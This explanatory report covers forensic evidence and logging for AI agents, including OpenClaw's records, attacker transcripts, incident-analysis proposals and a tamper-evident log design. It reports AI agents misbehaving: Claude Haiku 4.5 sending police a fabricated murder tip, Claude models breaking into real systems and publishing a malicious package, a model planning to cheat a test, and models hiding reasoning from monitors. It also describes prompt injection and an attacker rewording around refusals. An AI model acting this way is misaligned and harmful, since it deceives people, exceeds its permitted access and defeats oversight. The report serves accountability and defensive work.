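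"Indeterminate" may be the only honest answer for somebody without access to the disk. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) argues this about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It conjectures that for any post an agent might write unprompted, some private instruction would have produced an identical one. If so, nobody can tell from the post alone whether a person was behind it. A very fast reaction suggests that no human was involved, but a slow one proves nothing. An examiner with the disk can also check the transcript, which should contain any message from the owner.

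### Missing and misleading records

The largest gap in OpenClaw's records is the context, the long text it assembles from persona files, memory, tool descriptions and the conversation and then sends to the model. OpenClaw does not keep a copy of this text. One file may list which memory and persona files went into the context and the number of characters from each. But Gruber and Hilgert found that this list does not persist reliably, and it may describe only the most recent state. It also omits the full tool descriptions sent to the model.

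The examiner therefore has to piece together the context. OpenClaw keeps dated backups of its settings, so the last backup before the incident shows roughly what the settings were at the time. Old tool calls that read or edited a memory file show what the file contained at that moment. In long conversations, the transcript marks where OpenClaw replaced earlier messages with a summary. After that point, the model may not have had the owner's exact words.

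The tools available to the agent are harder to establish. The best source is a set of entries in the runtime logs, which are separate from the transcripts. These entries aren't linked to a conversation, so the examiner has to match them by time. OpenClaw also deletes log files older than 24 hours, and this limit is hard-coded, so the owner cannot change it in the settings. The deletion happens when the logging component starts or its settings change, so an owner who restarts OpenClaw to find out what went wrong can destroy the evidence.

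The study describes no limit on how long OpenClaw's transcripts are kept, but other agents have one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps most transcripts on the user's machine for 30 days by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A customer who complains after six weeks may find nothing left there, unless the user had set a longer period.

Reasoning text is also incomplete, in this case because OpenClaw saves only what the model's provider returns. For current Claude and Gemini models, as for Codex, the provider returns a summary and an encrypted block. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but even full reasoning text can mislead, so a summary can at most suggest what to investigate.

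A transcript can also mislead an examiner about what the owner knew. With some models, including Gemini, OpenClaw forwards only the final answer to the messaging app, while the transcript on disk also contains the reasoning and the tool calls. An examiner who reads the transcript might conclude that the owner watched the agent send the contract, when the owner saw only a message that the task was done. OpenClaw can also hold risky commands until a person approves them, but the study's list of evidence has no file that records those approvals.

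The label "user" causes the most direct errors about who gave an instruction. When OpenClaw starts a sub-agent, the parent agent writes the task, but the sub-agent's transcript records it as a message from the user. An examiner who reads only that transcript could conclude that a human gave the order. To trace the task to the parent, the examiner has to find the parent's tool call that started the sub-agent or an index entry that names the parent. OpenClaw may delete the index entry when the sub-agent finishes, though the transcript often stays on the disk.

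Messages between existing conversations had the same fault, and here OpenClaw's developers treated it as a security flaw. GitLab's *OpenClaw inter-session prompts could be treated as direct user instructions* (2026), an entry in a software vulnerability database, explains that OpenClaw saved these messages under the role "user" without recording where they came from. Both the receiving agent and a later reader could mistake them for the owner's words. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22455 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) describes the flaw as confusion over where instructions came from and lists every version up to 2026.2.12 as affected, including the one Gruber and Hilgert studied. Later versions record the source. For older transcripts, an examiner should search the other conversations for a matching outgoing message before attributing an instruction to the owner.

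### Checking one log against another

OpenClaw records each tool call in both the transcript and the runtime log. The transcript contains the call and its result, and the log has one entry for when the tool starts and another for when it ends. Both records use the same identifier for the call, so if someone removes the email command from the transcript but not from the log, the log will contain an identifier that the transcript lacks. Gruber and Hilgert treat such a mismatch as a possible sign of tampering, and they published a program that looks for it.

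The check works only while the runtime log exists, which may be for a single day. A mismatch might also come from a crash. If the same person could edit both records, a match proves little. OpenClaw writes both records on the same machine, so a fault in OpenClaw could affect both.

A log from different software is a stronger check. agentdfir, an open-source tool for examining agents, compares an agent's transcript with records made by the operating system or a security product. If the operating system recorded a command at 14:05 that is missing from the transcript, the examiner has evidence of it that does not depend on the agent's software, although the operating system's log will not show why the command was run. agentdfir also tries to establish who wrote each line of a standing instruction file and whether the line came from a tool result, which addresses one of the gaps in OpenClaw's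 records.

### Prompts recovered from attackers

Gruber and Hilgert typed the instructions in their experiment themselves. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, a June 2026 report by the security research group OALABS, describes transcripts from an attacker who did not expect anyone to read them. The attacker had taken over a server and used it as a base, and the server's owner copied the attacker's working folder before cleaning up. The folder held more than 1,000 sessions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with the attacker's prompts, the tool calls, the models' reasoning text and the refusals. It also documented break-ins at at least 14 companies.

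Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that in many cases the attacker "supplied only vague, low-skill prompts" and left the technical work to Claude. In Gruber and Hilgert's scheme, most of the individual steps would count as derived from an ambiguous instruction. That category would be misleading if a court took it to reduce the attacker's responsibility, because the attacker's aim was plain enough even though the prompts were vague about method.

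The transcripts are also evidence of whether the attacker had authorisation. The attacker told the models that the work was part of an authorised security test. A transcript can prove that somebody made this claim, but not that it was true. Later prompts undermine the claim, because the attacker asked Claude to estimate how much ransom the stolen data might bring. Claude refused on policy grounds nine times and Codex once in more than 1,000 sessions, and the attacker usually reworded the request and carried on. A prosecutor could use those exchanges to show that the attacker had received a warning.

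Identifying "the user" was harder. The attacker had copied Claude Code, along with its history, from a software developer whose server the attacker had broken into. The folder contained months of the developer's website projects as well as the attacks, and the logs indicate that both people used the same installation. OALABS told them apart by putting the sessions in chronological order. An examiner with only a single transcript or the account name might have blamed the developer.

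The researchers formed a view of who the attacker was largely because the attacker was careless. The attacker asked Claude to edit a CV that included a full name, and in another session confirmed a home internet address. The logs were not sealed, so the attacker could have altered them, but it is hard to see why anyone would plant such damaging material about themselves. The logs contained nothing to confirm that the attacker made money from the data.

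*Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 study by Cisco's security research group Talos, draws on a larger collection of logs from people misusing AI. One operator of a bulk-email system gave orders as short as "u do it". The logs in that case include drafts of campaign emails but do not show whether anyone sent them. For another operator, the researchers recovered no conversations, only the standing instructions, a permission file with 121 patterns of commands the agent could run without asking, and the resulting tools, logs and output. Instruction and permission files are good evidence of what the operator wanted and allowed in general, but they do not establish what the operator asked for on a given day.

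### The earlier study of AutoGen

OpenClaw and the coding agents keep transcripts by default, but some agent software keeps far less. *Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen* (Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues, 2024) examined a toolkit for building teams of agents that talk to one another. The study ran two agents, both using GPT-3.5, on a Windows 10 virtual machine. One agent solved the task, and the other stood in for the human user and judged the answers. The three tasks were to write a program that counts prime numbers, to draft a sales email for car insurance and to show code that might crash a program.

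For each task, the researchers recorded the network traffic, stopped the program after three messages between the agents, and immediately saved copies of the disk and working memory. The disk showed when AutoGen was installed. The network traffic showed connections to OpenAI, but encryption hid the contents. Only the working memory held pieces of the model's answers, and what survived varied by task. AutoGen once had a logging function, but its developers had removed it by the version studied.

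The researchers asked, among other things, whether an examiner could tell a person's prompts from an agent's. They could recover the person's first message because it was in the script that started the program, but they found too little else to answer the question. The test conditions were also more favorable than in most real cases, since an examiner can rarely copy a computer's memory seconds after the event.

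For AutoGen, Gruber and Hilgert find nothing to put in two of their five classes, reasoning and actions. They attribute this partly to the missing logs and partly to the earlier researchers' methods, which did not treat reasoning text as a kind of evidence. The choice of model probably mattered too, because GPT-3.5 did not produce separate reasoning text. The comparison shows that an examiner's chances of finding evidence depend heavily on whether the software's developers decided to save conversations, which they probably did for convenience or debugging. It does not show that OpenClaw is better designed for investigations in general.

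### What one version can establish

Gruber and Hilgert's laboratory study of a single version gives strong evidence of where the software stores its records, what the fields mean and which records it deletes, because they had both the source code and the results of known actions. When they repeated an action, file locations, settings files and folder layouts stayed the same, but the model's reasoning, its choice of tools and the memories it wrote varied. An examiner can therefore rely on the study to find the memory folder, but the absence of a trace seen in the laboratory does not prove that an event never happened.

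Findings about defaults go out of date quickly. According to the release notes for *npm openclaw 2026.5.24-beta.2* (2026), a test version from May, sub-agents now start by default with two files, one with general instructions and one about tools, and no longer receive the owner's profile or the agent's memory. An examiner who applied the wrong version's defaults could attribute a sub-agent's action to a memory entry it never received. The first step in a real case is to establish which version was running at the time.

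The study covers one operating system and a set of representative actions. It did not test how long the traces last, and it gives no error rate for attribution. Gruber and Hilgert checked the files they recovered against actions they had performed themselves. They do not report asking an examiner who did not know what had happened to determine from a disk image who had ordered a particular action.

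## A proposal for what incident investigators should receive

Gruber and Hilgert had to work with whatever OpenClaw saved. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, published in August 2025, Ezell and colleagues list the ways an agent can come to cause harm and work out what developers and operators should save so that an investigator can tell which one occurred.

Two of the three authors had also worked on *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), which considered agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways for outsiders to see what agents are doing. An identifier is a label or credential that links an action to a particular agent and, through it, to the agent's operator. The owner of a damaged system can use it to find out whom to contact. Hugging Face went a week without knowing whose agents had attacked it, although agents using stolen access would have been unlikely to present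 an identifier. Identifiers also don't include the instructions an agent was given, a gap the 2025 proposal tries to fill.

Public incident databases rely on news articles and voluntary reports, which rarely include prompts or reasoning text. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper, a draft European code of practice asked companies for a "root cause analysis" of serious incidents, but the EU had not described how to do one.

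### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues adapt their framework from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from the pilot's error to the conditions the pilot was working in, then to supervision and company policy. For agents, they propose system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors are faults that exist before the agent starts a task, in the training data, the training method, the system prompt or the scaffolding (the software around the model). In May 2025, for example, someone changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Contextual factors belong to the particular task, such as a vague request, a tool with more access than the job needs, or a web page with planted text. Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent does with its inputs. It may overlook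 or misread information, choose badly, or carry out a sound plan incorrectly. The term "cognitive errors" refers here to flaws that an observer can see in the agent's behaviour, and does not imply that a model thinks as people do.

A single incident usually has causes of all three kinds. In the support ticket example, the scaffolding put a stranger's text into the context unmarked, the agent had an unnecessary tool for emailing strangers, and the model treated the planted line as a command.

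Public information was not enough to fully explain the paper's one case study, EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could name a likely factor of each kind, but they could not tell which of two cognitive errors occurred. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have identified the commands as malicious and complied anyway. The two errors need different fixes, so an outsider also can't judge whether Microsoft's patch was adequate. To find out, an investigator would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning text and the documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the patch.

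### What developers and operators would keep

The largest item on the list is an activity log for every component, including filters, parsers and any second model that checks the first. Every component needs one because text can change as it moves through the software. Suppose a coding agent fails to fix a bug because its scaffolding passed on only part of the error messages. The terminal's log would contain all the messages and the model's log only the shortened version, so an investigator would need both to see that the scaffolding was at fault.

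The next item is system documentation and access. Developers would keep the exact model and system version, settings such as the random seed, and a change log for each new version. In serious cases they would also let investigators run the same version under the same conditions. The Hugging Face investigators had no such access to the main model.

Ezell and colleagues also want investigators to know what the agent could do with each tool, how it got access (for example, with the user's password or an account it had created), what errors occurred, and what state the tool was in before, during and after use. An activity log may omit some of this. For example, if a browser agent's log consists of screenshots, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session.

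Under the proposal, an incident report would contain the version, a description of the tools and a redacted log, while the company would hold the complete log until an investigator asked for it. Companies would keep complete logs for a default period, and longer if an investigation follows or the agent does riskier work such as making purchases. The proposal cites Anthropic, which kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected policy violation. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements under which the provider stores nothing.

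The proposal is a list based on reasoning, and nobody has tested it on a real investigation with full logs. It also doesn't require tamper-evident storage, so an investigator who received everything on the list would still have to rely on the sender's honesty.

### Who should do what

A later set of ten principles for managing agents goes further on this point. It appears in a companion document from a May 2026 meeting in Singapore, where scientists, AI companies and government institutes met to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Under the auditability principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during its work and afterwards.

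Under the Singapore principle, agent developers build the logging, which should capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning text. They also give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers (operators in this report) protect the logs against tampering and set up alerts on them. When several agents work together, whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that assigns tasks to them, has to keep their logs consistent with one another.

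That last duty would have helped the OpenClaw examiner who found a parent agent's order labelled as a user's message. But it only works if somebody runs the orchestration, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves on a message board that OpenAI had never intended to provide.

Two parts of the Singapore division are doubtful. It has agent developers log how retrieved information influenced a decision, which software cannot observe directly. It also gives model developers no auditability duty, although they may hold system messages and reasoning text that nobody else can read.

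### Eight fields and the claims they bear on

The table below turns these proposals into eight fields that an investigator could request. Ezell and colleagues ask for six of them in some form. The other two are additions, covering approvals and who wrote each text in the context. The second and third columns appear in neither proposal and are synthesized from the cases described so far.

| Field | Claim it could support or defeat | Who usually holds it |
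|---|---|---|
| Exact context at each step | "We told the agent not to do this." The rule may never have reached the model, or may have dropped out. | Operator; model developer for hidden system messages |
| Source of each instruction | "The user asked for it." A stranger or another agent may have written the line. | Operator for the route; mail, ticket or web service for the author |
| Model and software versions | "The developer's product was faulty." The operator may have skipped an update that fixed the fault. | Model developer and agent developer |
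| Permissions in force | "The agent exceeded its access." The operator may have granted that access. | Operator; sometimes the user |
| Approvals, with what the approver saw | "A person agreed to this." The screen may have hidden the recipient or the file. | Operator |
| Tool call as sent | "The agent did it." The tool may have changed or repeated a harmless request. | Operator; receiving service |
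| Observed effect | "The action caused this loss." The call may have failed, or the loss may have come earlier. | Receiving service or injured party |
| Time | "We acted on that instruction", or "we did not know yet." The order of events may rule either out. | Each party, by its own clock |

The last column shows a problem for anyone the agent has harmed. The injured party usually has evidence of the effect and when it happened, but must ask a possible defendant for nearly everything about the agent's instructions. The service that received the agent's call is a valuable source because it may have its own copy of the call and no stake in the owner's explanation of it.

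Most of the fields are also much weaker evidence on their own. A log entry reading "approved" proves little unless it includes the text shown on the approval screen. The record of permissions also needs a timestamp, since an operator may have tightened them after the incident.

### The false murder tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) without naming the police department, which then identified itself.

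In an automated test, Anthropic had told the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about a killing and had a tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report, the model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page did not describe a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

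The public accounts answer the questions about the action and its effect fairly well. Anthropic published the wording of the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the submission in their website's records, marked as spam, and said it had never reached them. The police also gave the exact time, 11:27 p.m. Two organisations with different interests therefore hold records of the same event, and the records agree. Few agent incidents have evidence this good, and it exists because the agent happened to write to a website that keeps submissions.

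Much less is public about the instructions. Anthropic has given only a summary, which says it had barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, but that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The accounts do not reproduce the full context, the version of the agent software, the technical limits on the agent's web access, or the reasoning text. They mention no human approval, which would be unusual in an automated test anyway. Anthropic says it is withholding some detail to protect the organisations involved, some of whose systems had weaknesses that Claude had exploited. That reason is weaker in this case, since the tip involved no such weakness and the police have spoken publicly.

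The source of the instruction is the hardest field to fill in. Anthropic had asked the model to invent tasks on pages that no person had chosen, and to perform them, so the idea of sending a tip probably came from the model. A provenance record that named only the immediate source would list the model, and a reader could miss Anthropic's request.

One company was the model developer, the agent developer and the operator, as in the Hugging Face case. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, called the voluntary disclosure encouraging but said it showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification". Anthropic has gone further elsewhere. After four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises, it published a complete transcript from one and agreed to let METR investigate all four.

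### Seventy-two days in the log

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. The evidence had been there for 72 days. Press reports say that Anthropic told the police on 7 October and met them the next day, while Anthropic's report gives 8 October as the date it shared the finding. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and about nine tenths of that delay passed before Anthropic found the tip.

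Nothing suggests that the log was incomplete or altered. Nobody had looked in it for this kind of event, even though Anthropic was searching its logs intensively at the time. Anthropic said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had run automated monitors over recent internal tests of pre-release models to find sandbox escapes and misconfigured sandboxes. The false tip fell outside that search because Haiku 4.5 had already been released and the test was supposed to use real websites.

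The size of the archive makes such gaps likely. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cybersecurity exercises in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three of the four incidents. The fourth, a break-in from January, was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. That set was discovered in August while staff were assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access for Claude to review. The search found no further cases "of similar or worse severity", a standard that could easily miss a false tip. It is not public whether the Philadelphia run was among those transcripts.

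This exposes a weakness in the proposal by Ezell and colleagues, which works best once somebody has reported an incident. In this case nobody could have reported one, because the police did not know about the tip and the model had left no name. Their plan to extend the storage period if an investigation follows would also have failed, since there was nothing yet to investigate. If a business customer had run the same agent under the 30-day default, Anthropic would have deleted its copy six weeks before 28 September. Their other suggestion, to store logs for longer wherever an agent does riskier work, would have helped only if someone had classed a test on random web pages as risky.

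The Singapore principle is stronger here because it makes operators responsible for alerts. An alert can be useful without explaining the agent's motives. A daily list of forms that test agents had sent to outside websites, with government addresses at the top, would probably have revealed the tip by the next morning. A signed identifier on the agent's web requests might also have helped the police, but only if someone had checked the spam folder.

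### Whether to store the reasoning text

Ezell and colleagues consider reasoning text relevant to all three kinds of cause, but the user's prompts relevant only to contextual factors. They cite an OpenAI agent that planned in its reasoning to cheat a test by skipping part of it. An investigator can use such a passage to decide where to look and to distinguish between explanations that fit the same action equally well. In the Philadelphia case, the model may have regarded the tip as sample text for an exercise, or it may have recognised a live police form and continued. Anthropic says Claude "appears to have only been producing example content" but adds that its view may change. Outsiders would want to see the reasoning text before accepting that explanation.

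Investigators would also have to be careful with a model's statements about what it believed. In one of the cybersecurity incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, after more thorough analysis that included rerunning the model with altered evidence, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it "should have avoided making such strong claims" on the basis of what Claude said it believed. The change matters for responsibility because under the earlier account the incident was mainly an operational failure, while under the later one, the model was also at fault.

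Automated readers can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that read reasoning text and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted that the environment was simulated.

Privacy is the most serious objection to storing the reasoning text. The text can repeat anything in the context, including a customer's medical details or a colleague's salary, and can add the agent's own guesses about people. Storing it is a risk even in a secure archive, and redacting it before publication does not remove that risk. Privacy law or a confidentiality agreement may also forbid a company from keeping the text at all.

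Developers fear that rivals could use the text to learn how a model works or to train their own models. Protecting trade secrets is a reason to limit who reads the text, but a weak reason to delete it, since the developer already has it. Having the model developer keep the full text and release it only to an appointed investigator would meet most of the concern. But the developer may be a party to the dispute, so somebody else should hold at least a hash of the text from the day of the event.

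A rule about reasoning text is also hard to write because the text varies so much between models. Some models return no separate reasoning text, others return only a summary, and even full texts differ in their value as evidence. In the same group of incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly wrote that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack it. An internal research model tested whether its surroundings were real and at first drew the wrong conclusion. An investigator who had learned to trust one model's reasoning would have had no basis for trusting another's.

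If the text matters in court, it could also become less informative. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour. A developer that expected to lose lawsuits over damaging passages would have a motive to train the model not to write them.

On balance, there is a good case for storing the text, provided it is kept for a limited time, access is restricted, and the exact model version is recorded with it. Investigators should use the text to decide what to test, but not treat it as proof.

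### Duties and foreseeability

An investigator who had all eight fields for the Philadelphia tip, sealed and complete, would know which rules were in the context, but not whether a false tip counts as "destructive" or whether Anthropic should have forbidden form submissions. Anthropic lists the case among those in which Claude submitted a sensitive form "when it should not have", so it expected better judgement from the model than its written rules required.

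That distinction would matter a great deal if a customer had run the test. The customer would say that Anthropic sold a model that invents eyewitness accounts. Anthropic would reply that the customer had sent an agent to random websites with permission to fill in forms. Both statements could be true, and the complete record would support them. A court would have to decide what each party owed the other and the police, based on contracts, product documentation, industry practice and the law.

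The framework of Ezell and colleagues cannot be used to make that decision either. They sort causes by which repair would help and say a single factor may belong in more than one category. This is sensible for preventing the next incident, because a better filter and a narrower set of tools are both worth having. But it does not rank the parties by fault, because a company may be able to fix a problem cheaply without having had a duty to do so earlier.

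Responsibility for carelessness also usually depends on what a party could have foreseen, and much of the evidence for that is outside the agent's log. Anthropic's list of forbidden actions suggests that the company took some care, but also that it knew an agent acting on real websites might do harm. Test results, risk assessments and staff messages from before 18 July would reveal more. The date of another case in Anthropic's report, in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission, would also help. If staff knew of that case before the Philadelphia test began, it would be much harder to argue that nobody could have expected the tip.

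## A tamper-evident flight recorder for agents

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) describes a logging system with tamper-evident storage, which the proposal by Ezell and colleagues does not require. The prototype, about 1,500 lines of Python, intercepts each tool call and writes an entry that the operator cannot later change without leaving evidence. The paper combines standard cryptographic methods with a list of fields designed for agents and measures the result.

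### Eight fields for each action

Every entry describes one action:

1. Intent: the tool that the model asked to use, with the arguments.
2. Policy evaluation: the automatic checks on the request, their verdicts and the version of the policy.
3. Human approval: who approved the action, when, and the text the approver saw.
4. Execution: the exact command or call that the software sent.
5. Effects: the returned value, the change or the error.
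6. Context provenance: hashes of the retrieved documents, references to earlier tool outputs, and whether the agent was working in a test or a live environment.
7. Code provenance: hashes of the agent software, the tool code and any add-ons.
8. Delegation provenance: if another agent handed over the task, its identity, the matching entry in its log and the authority it passed on.

Recording intent and execution in separate fields helps divide blame between a model and a tool. In the support ticket example, if the model asked to email the file to the employee but a faulty tool sent it to a stranger, the two fields would differ.

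The list is weaker on instructions. The entry for the email would include a hash of the ticket, so an investigator with the ticket could prove that the agent retrieved exactly that text. But no field holds the employee's request or the operator's standing instructions. The recorder also leaves out the model's reasoning text, partly for the privacy and trade-secret reasons given earlier and partly because a model's provider may forbid customers from logging it.

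### The hash chain

A hash depends on the exact bytes of an entry. Two programs could write the same entry with its fields in a different order, or with a number as 5 instead of 5.0, and get different hashes, which would falsely suggest tampering. To prevent this, before hashing an entry, the recorder converts it to deterministic CBOR, a binary format with fixed rules for the order of fields and the form of numbers.

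Each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it. Here is a chain of four entries from the support ticket case, with invented hashes cut to four characters (a real one has 64):

| Entry | Content | Stored hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the ticket | 0000 | 7a41 |
| 2 | Fetch the customer file; no human approval | 7a41 | c35e |
| 3 | Email the file to an outside address | c35e | 51d0 |
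| 4 | Write a summary for the employee | 51d0 | e8b7 |

Suppose the operator later changes entry 2 to read "approved by the employee". The hash of entry 2 becomes, say, 9f26, but entry 3 still contains c35e. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch.

The operator can repair it. Writing 9f26 into entry 3 changes that entry's hash to 0d94, and writing 0d94 into entry 4 changes that entry's hash to b603. The four entries are then consistent again, and a reader who has only the log cannot detect the change. A customer who wrote down the original final hash, e8b7, can detect it because the log now ends in b603. That one hash is enough to protect all four entries because it depends on each of them.

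### Batches, roots and anchors

Depositing a hash with an outsider after every action would be slow and expensive, so the recorder groups entries into batches (of 100 in the main tests) and uses a Merkle tree to reduce each batch to a single hash. It hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the last two steps until one hash remains, called the root.

The tree also lets the owner prove that an entry belongs to a batch with only a few hashes. The owner supplies the entry and, for each round, the one hash that the entry's branch was paired with. The checker hashes the entry, joins the result to the first partner hash, hashes the pair, and repeats this up to the root. Each round halves the number of hashes, so six rounds can handle at most 64 entries and seven can handle 128. A batch of 100 therefore needs seven partner hashes, or 224 bytes. Without the tree,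 the owner would have to supply the hashes of all 99 other entries. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, also measured seven hashes for 100 entries in a similar log, and 14 for 10,000.

The recorder then links the batches:

R_t = H(M_t || R_{t-1})

Here M_t is the Merkle root of batch t, R_{t-1} is the result for the previous batch, H is the hash function, and || joins two values end to end. The first batch uses 32 zero bytes in place of a previous result. If somebody removes a whole batch, the next batch's recorded result no longer matches the recomputed one. To verify a single entry, a checker needs R_{t-1} as well as the seven partner hashes.

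Finally, the recorder writes each R_t to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy and extend, so no single company can rewrite it. The ledger stores R_t, a link to the previous result, the depositor's address, the batch number and the time, but none of the log's content.

The operator can still rewrite entries that it has not yet anchored. At one action per second and 100 actions per batch, those entries cover up to the last 100 seconds. If the operator stops making deposits for an afternoon, it can rewrite that whole afternoon's entries, so somebody has to watch for late deposits.

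Anchoring also exposes equivocation, which means showing different versions of a log to different people. The support company could give its insurer a log in which the employee approved the transfer and give the customer one with no approval. Each chain would pass every internal check, but only one could match the anchored value. This works only if outsiders know which address the recorder deposits from. Otherwise, the company could anchor both versions from different addresses and choose between them later. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore want each operator to publish its address, for example in a signed statement. If two deposits from that address carry the same batch number, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

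### Older logs and other places to keep the hash

Bindschaedler and colleagues trace the hash chain to *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey. Their method protects the entries a computer wrote before an intruder took it over. Nobody can trust what the computer writes afterwards, and that limit still applies.

In 2009, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach arranged log entries in a growing tree, called a history tree, so that a checker no longer had to read the whole chain. According to Zhang, a proof for a log of 80 million events is only 3 kilobytes.

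Certificate Transparency, published in 2013, uses such trees to record web certificates in public logs. Browsers rely on these certificates, issued by companies called certificate authorities, to confirm that a website is genuine. A bank can search the logs for certificates that somebody obtained in its name. The logs provide an inclusion proof for a single certificate and a consistency proof, which shows that today's log begins with all of yesterday's. Observers can compare the roots they received to check whether a log operator is showing different versions to different people. These logs now cover billions of certificates.

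A blockchain is only one of several places where an operator can deposit a hash:

| Place | Whom the reader must trust | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage, which refuses to change or delete what it holds | Whoever controls the storage | Often the operator, who may keep a second log elsewhere | Internal audits |
| Timestamping service, which signs the hash with the time | The service | It proves a date, but the operator may have had two logs stamped | Partners who agreed on a service |
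| Transparency log | The log's operator, and observers who compare roots | Both sides must accept that log | An industry with a shared log |
| Public blockchain | The ledger itself, as long as it keeps running | Higher cost, and delays when the network is busy | Parties with no prior agreement |

Bindschaedler and colleagues favour the blockchain for disputes between organisations because the parties need not agree beforehand on whom to trust. They compared the options by argument, without building or testing the alternatives. The advantage is limited because outsiders still have to know the right address, and somebody still has to store the entries and hand them over. A court might also accept a timestamp from an established service, even if the parties had never discussed it.

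For a support company and its business customers, a contract that names a timestamping service would probably provide most of the blockchain's benefit with less trouble. The blockchain is more useful to a stranger whom the agent has harmed. Write-once storage that the operator controls is the weakest choice in either case, although it protects well against an intruder or a dishonest employee.

### Disclosing a few events

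The customer's lawyer may need only three entries out of a thousand, and the others may contain private data about other people. The recorder therefore splits each entry in two. A short record goes into the chain and the tree, and it holds the sequence number, the time, the tool's name and a hash of the full content. The recorder encrypts the full content, called the payload, and stores it separately.

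Each payload has its own key. The recorder starts from one master secret, derives a key K_t for each batch, and then derives a key k_{t,i} for each event i in that batch:

K_t = HKDF(master, t)

k_{t,i} = HKDF(K_t, i)

HKDF is a one-way function that turns a secret and a label into a new key. Someone who has the new key cannot use it to recover the secret or the keys of other events.

To disclose three events, the operator gives the lawyer the three event keys, the encrypted payloads, the short records and the inclusion proofs. For each event, the lawyer decrypts the payload, hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the short record. The lawyer then uses the inclusion proof to compute the tree's root from the record and compares it with the root on the blockchain.

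The scheme depends on the operator's cooperation. If a court orders the operator to surrender K_t, the key exposes every event in the batch, even if the case concerns only one. If the operator loses or destroys the payloads, the anchor still proves that the entries existed, but nobody can read them. The short records limit how far an operator can mislead by choosing what to disclose. If the lawyer has the complete sequence of records, the operator cannot hand over events 37 and 39 and deny that event 38, an email, took place.

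Anyone who holds the short records can also see which tools the agent used and when. If a payload is short and predictable and contains no random data, they could guess it, hash the guess and see whether the hashes match.

### What the tests measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote a program that simulates an agent making up to 10,000 tool calls of eight kinds. They compared five versions of the recorder, each adding one layer to the one before, and timed each version in 30 runs on one Apple computer. In a separate test of detection, they tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions.

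| Version | Median time per event (microseconds) | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions caught | Reorderings caught | Second histories caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With the eight fields | 6.0 | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With the hash chain | 48.2 | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With the Merkle tree | 48.8 | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With anchoring | 47.6 | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

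The paper says that the full system "adds" about 48 microseconds per event, but this is its total time, which is about 27 microseconds more than the plain log takes. Both figures are tiny compared with the time a typical tool call takes. About one event in a hundred takes about 30 milliseconds because the recorder has to close the batch and sign the deposit, which a live system could do in the background.

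The researchers also replayed five real sessions of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent. The full system took about 14 microseconds longer than the plain log. These sessions contained only 38 events, with no approvals and no handovers between agents, so they provide little evidence of how the recorder handles either.

Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 takes 1,000 deposits. To estimate the cost, the researchers made 100 deposits on a test network, measured the computing work each required, and multiplied it by assumed prices. The 1,000 deposits would cost $2.30 on a layer-2 network, a cheaper system built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. With batches of ten, the layer-2 cost rises to $22.95, but the operator can rewrite only the last ten seconds of the record. These amounts are rough guides because fees change constantly.

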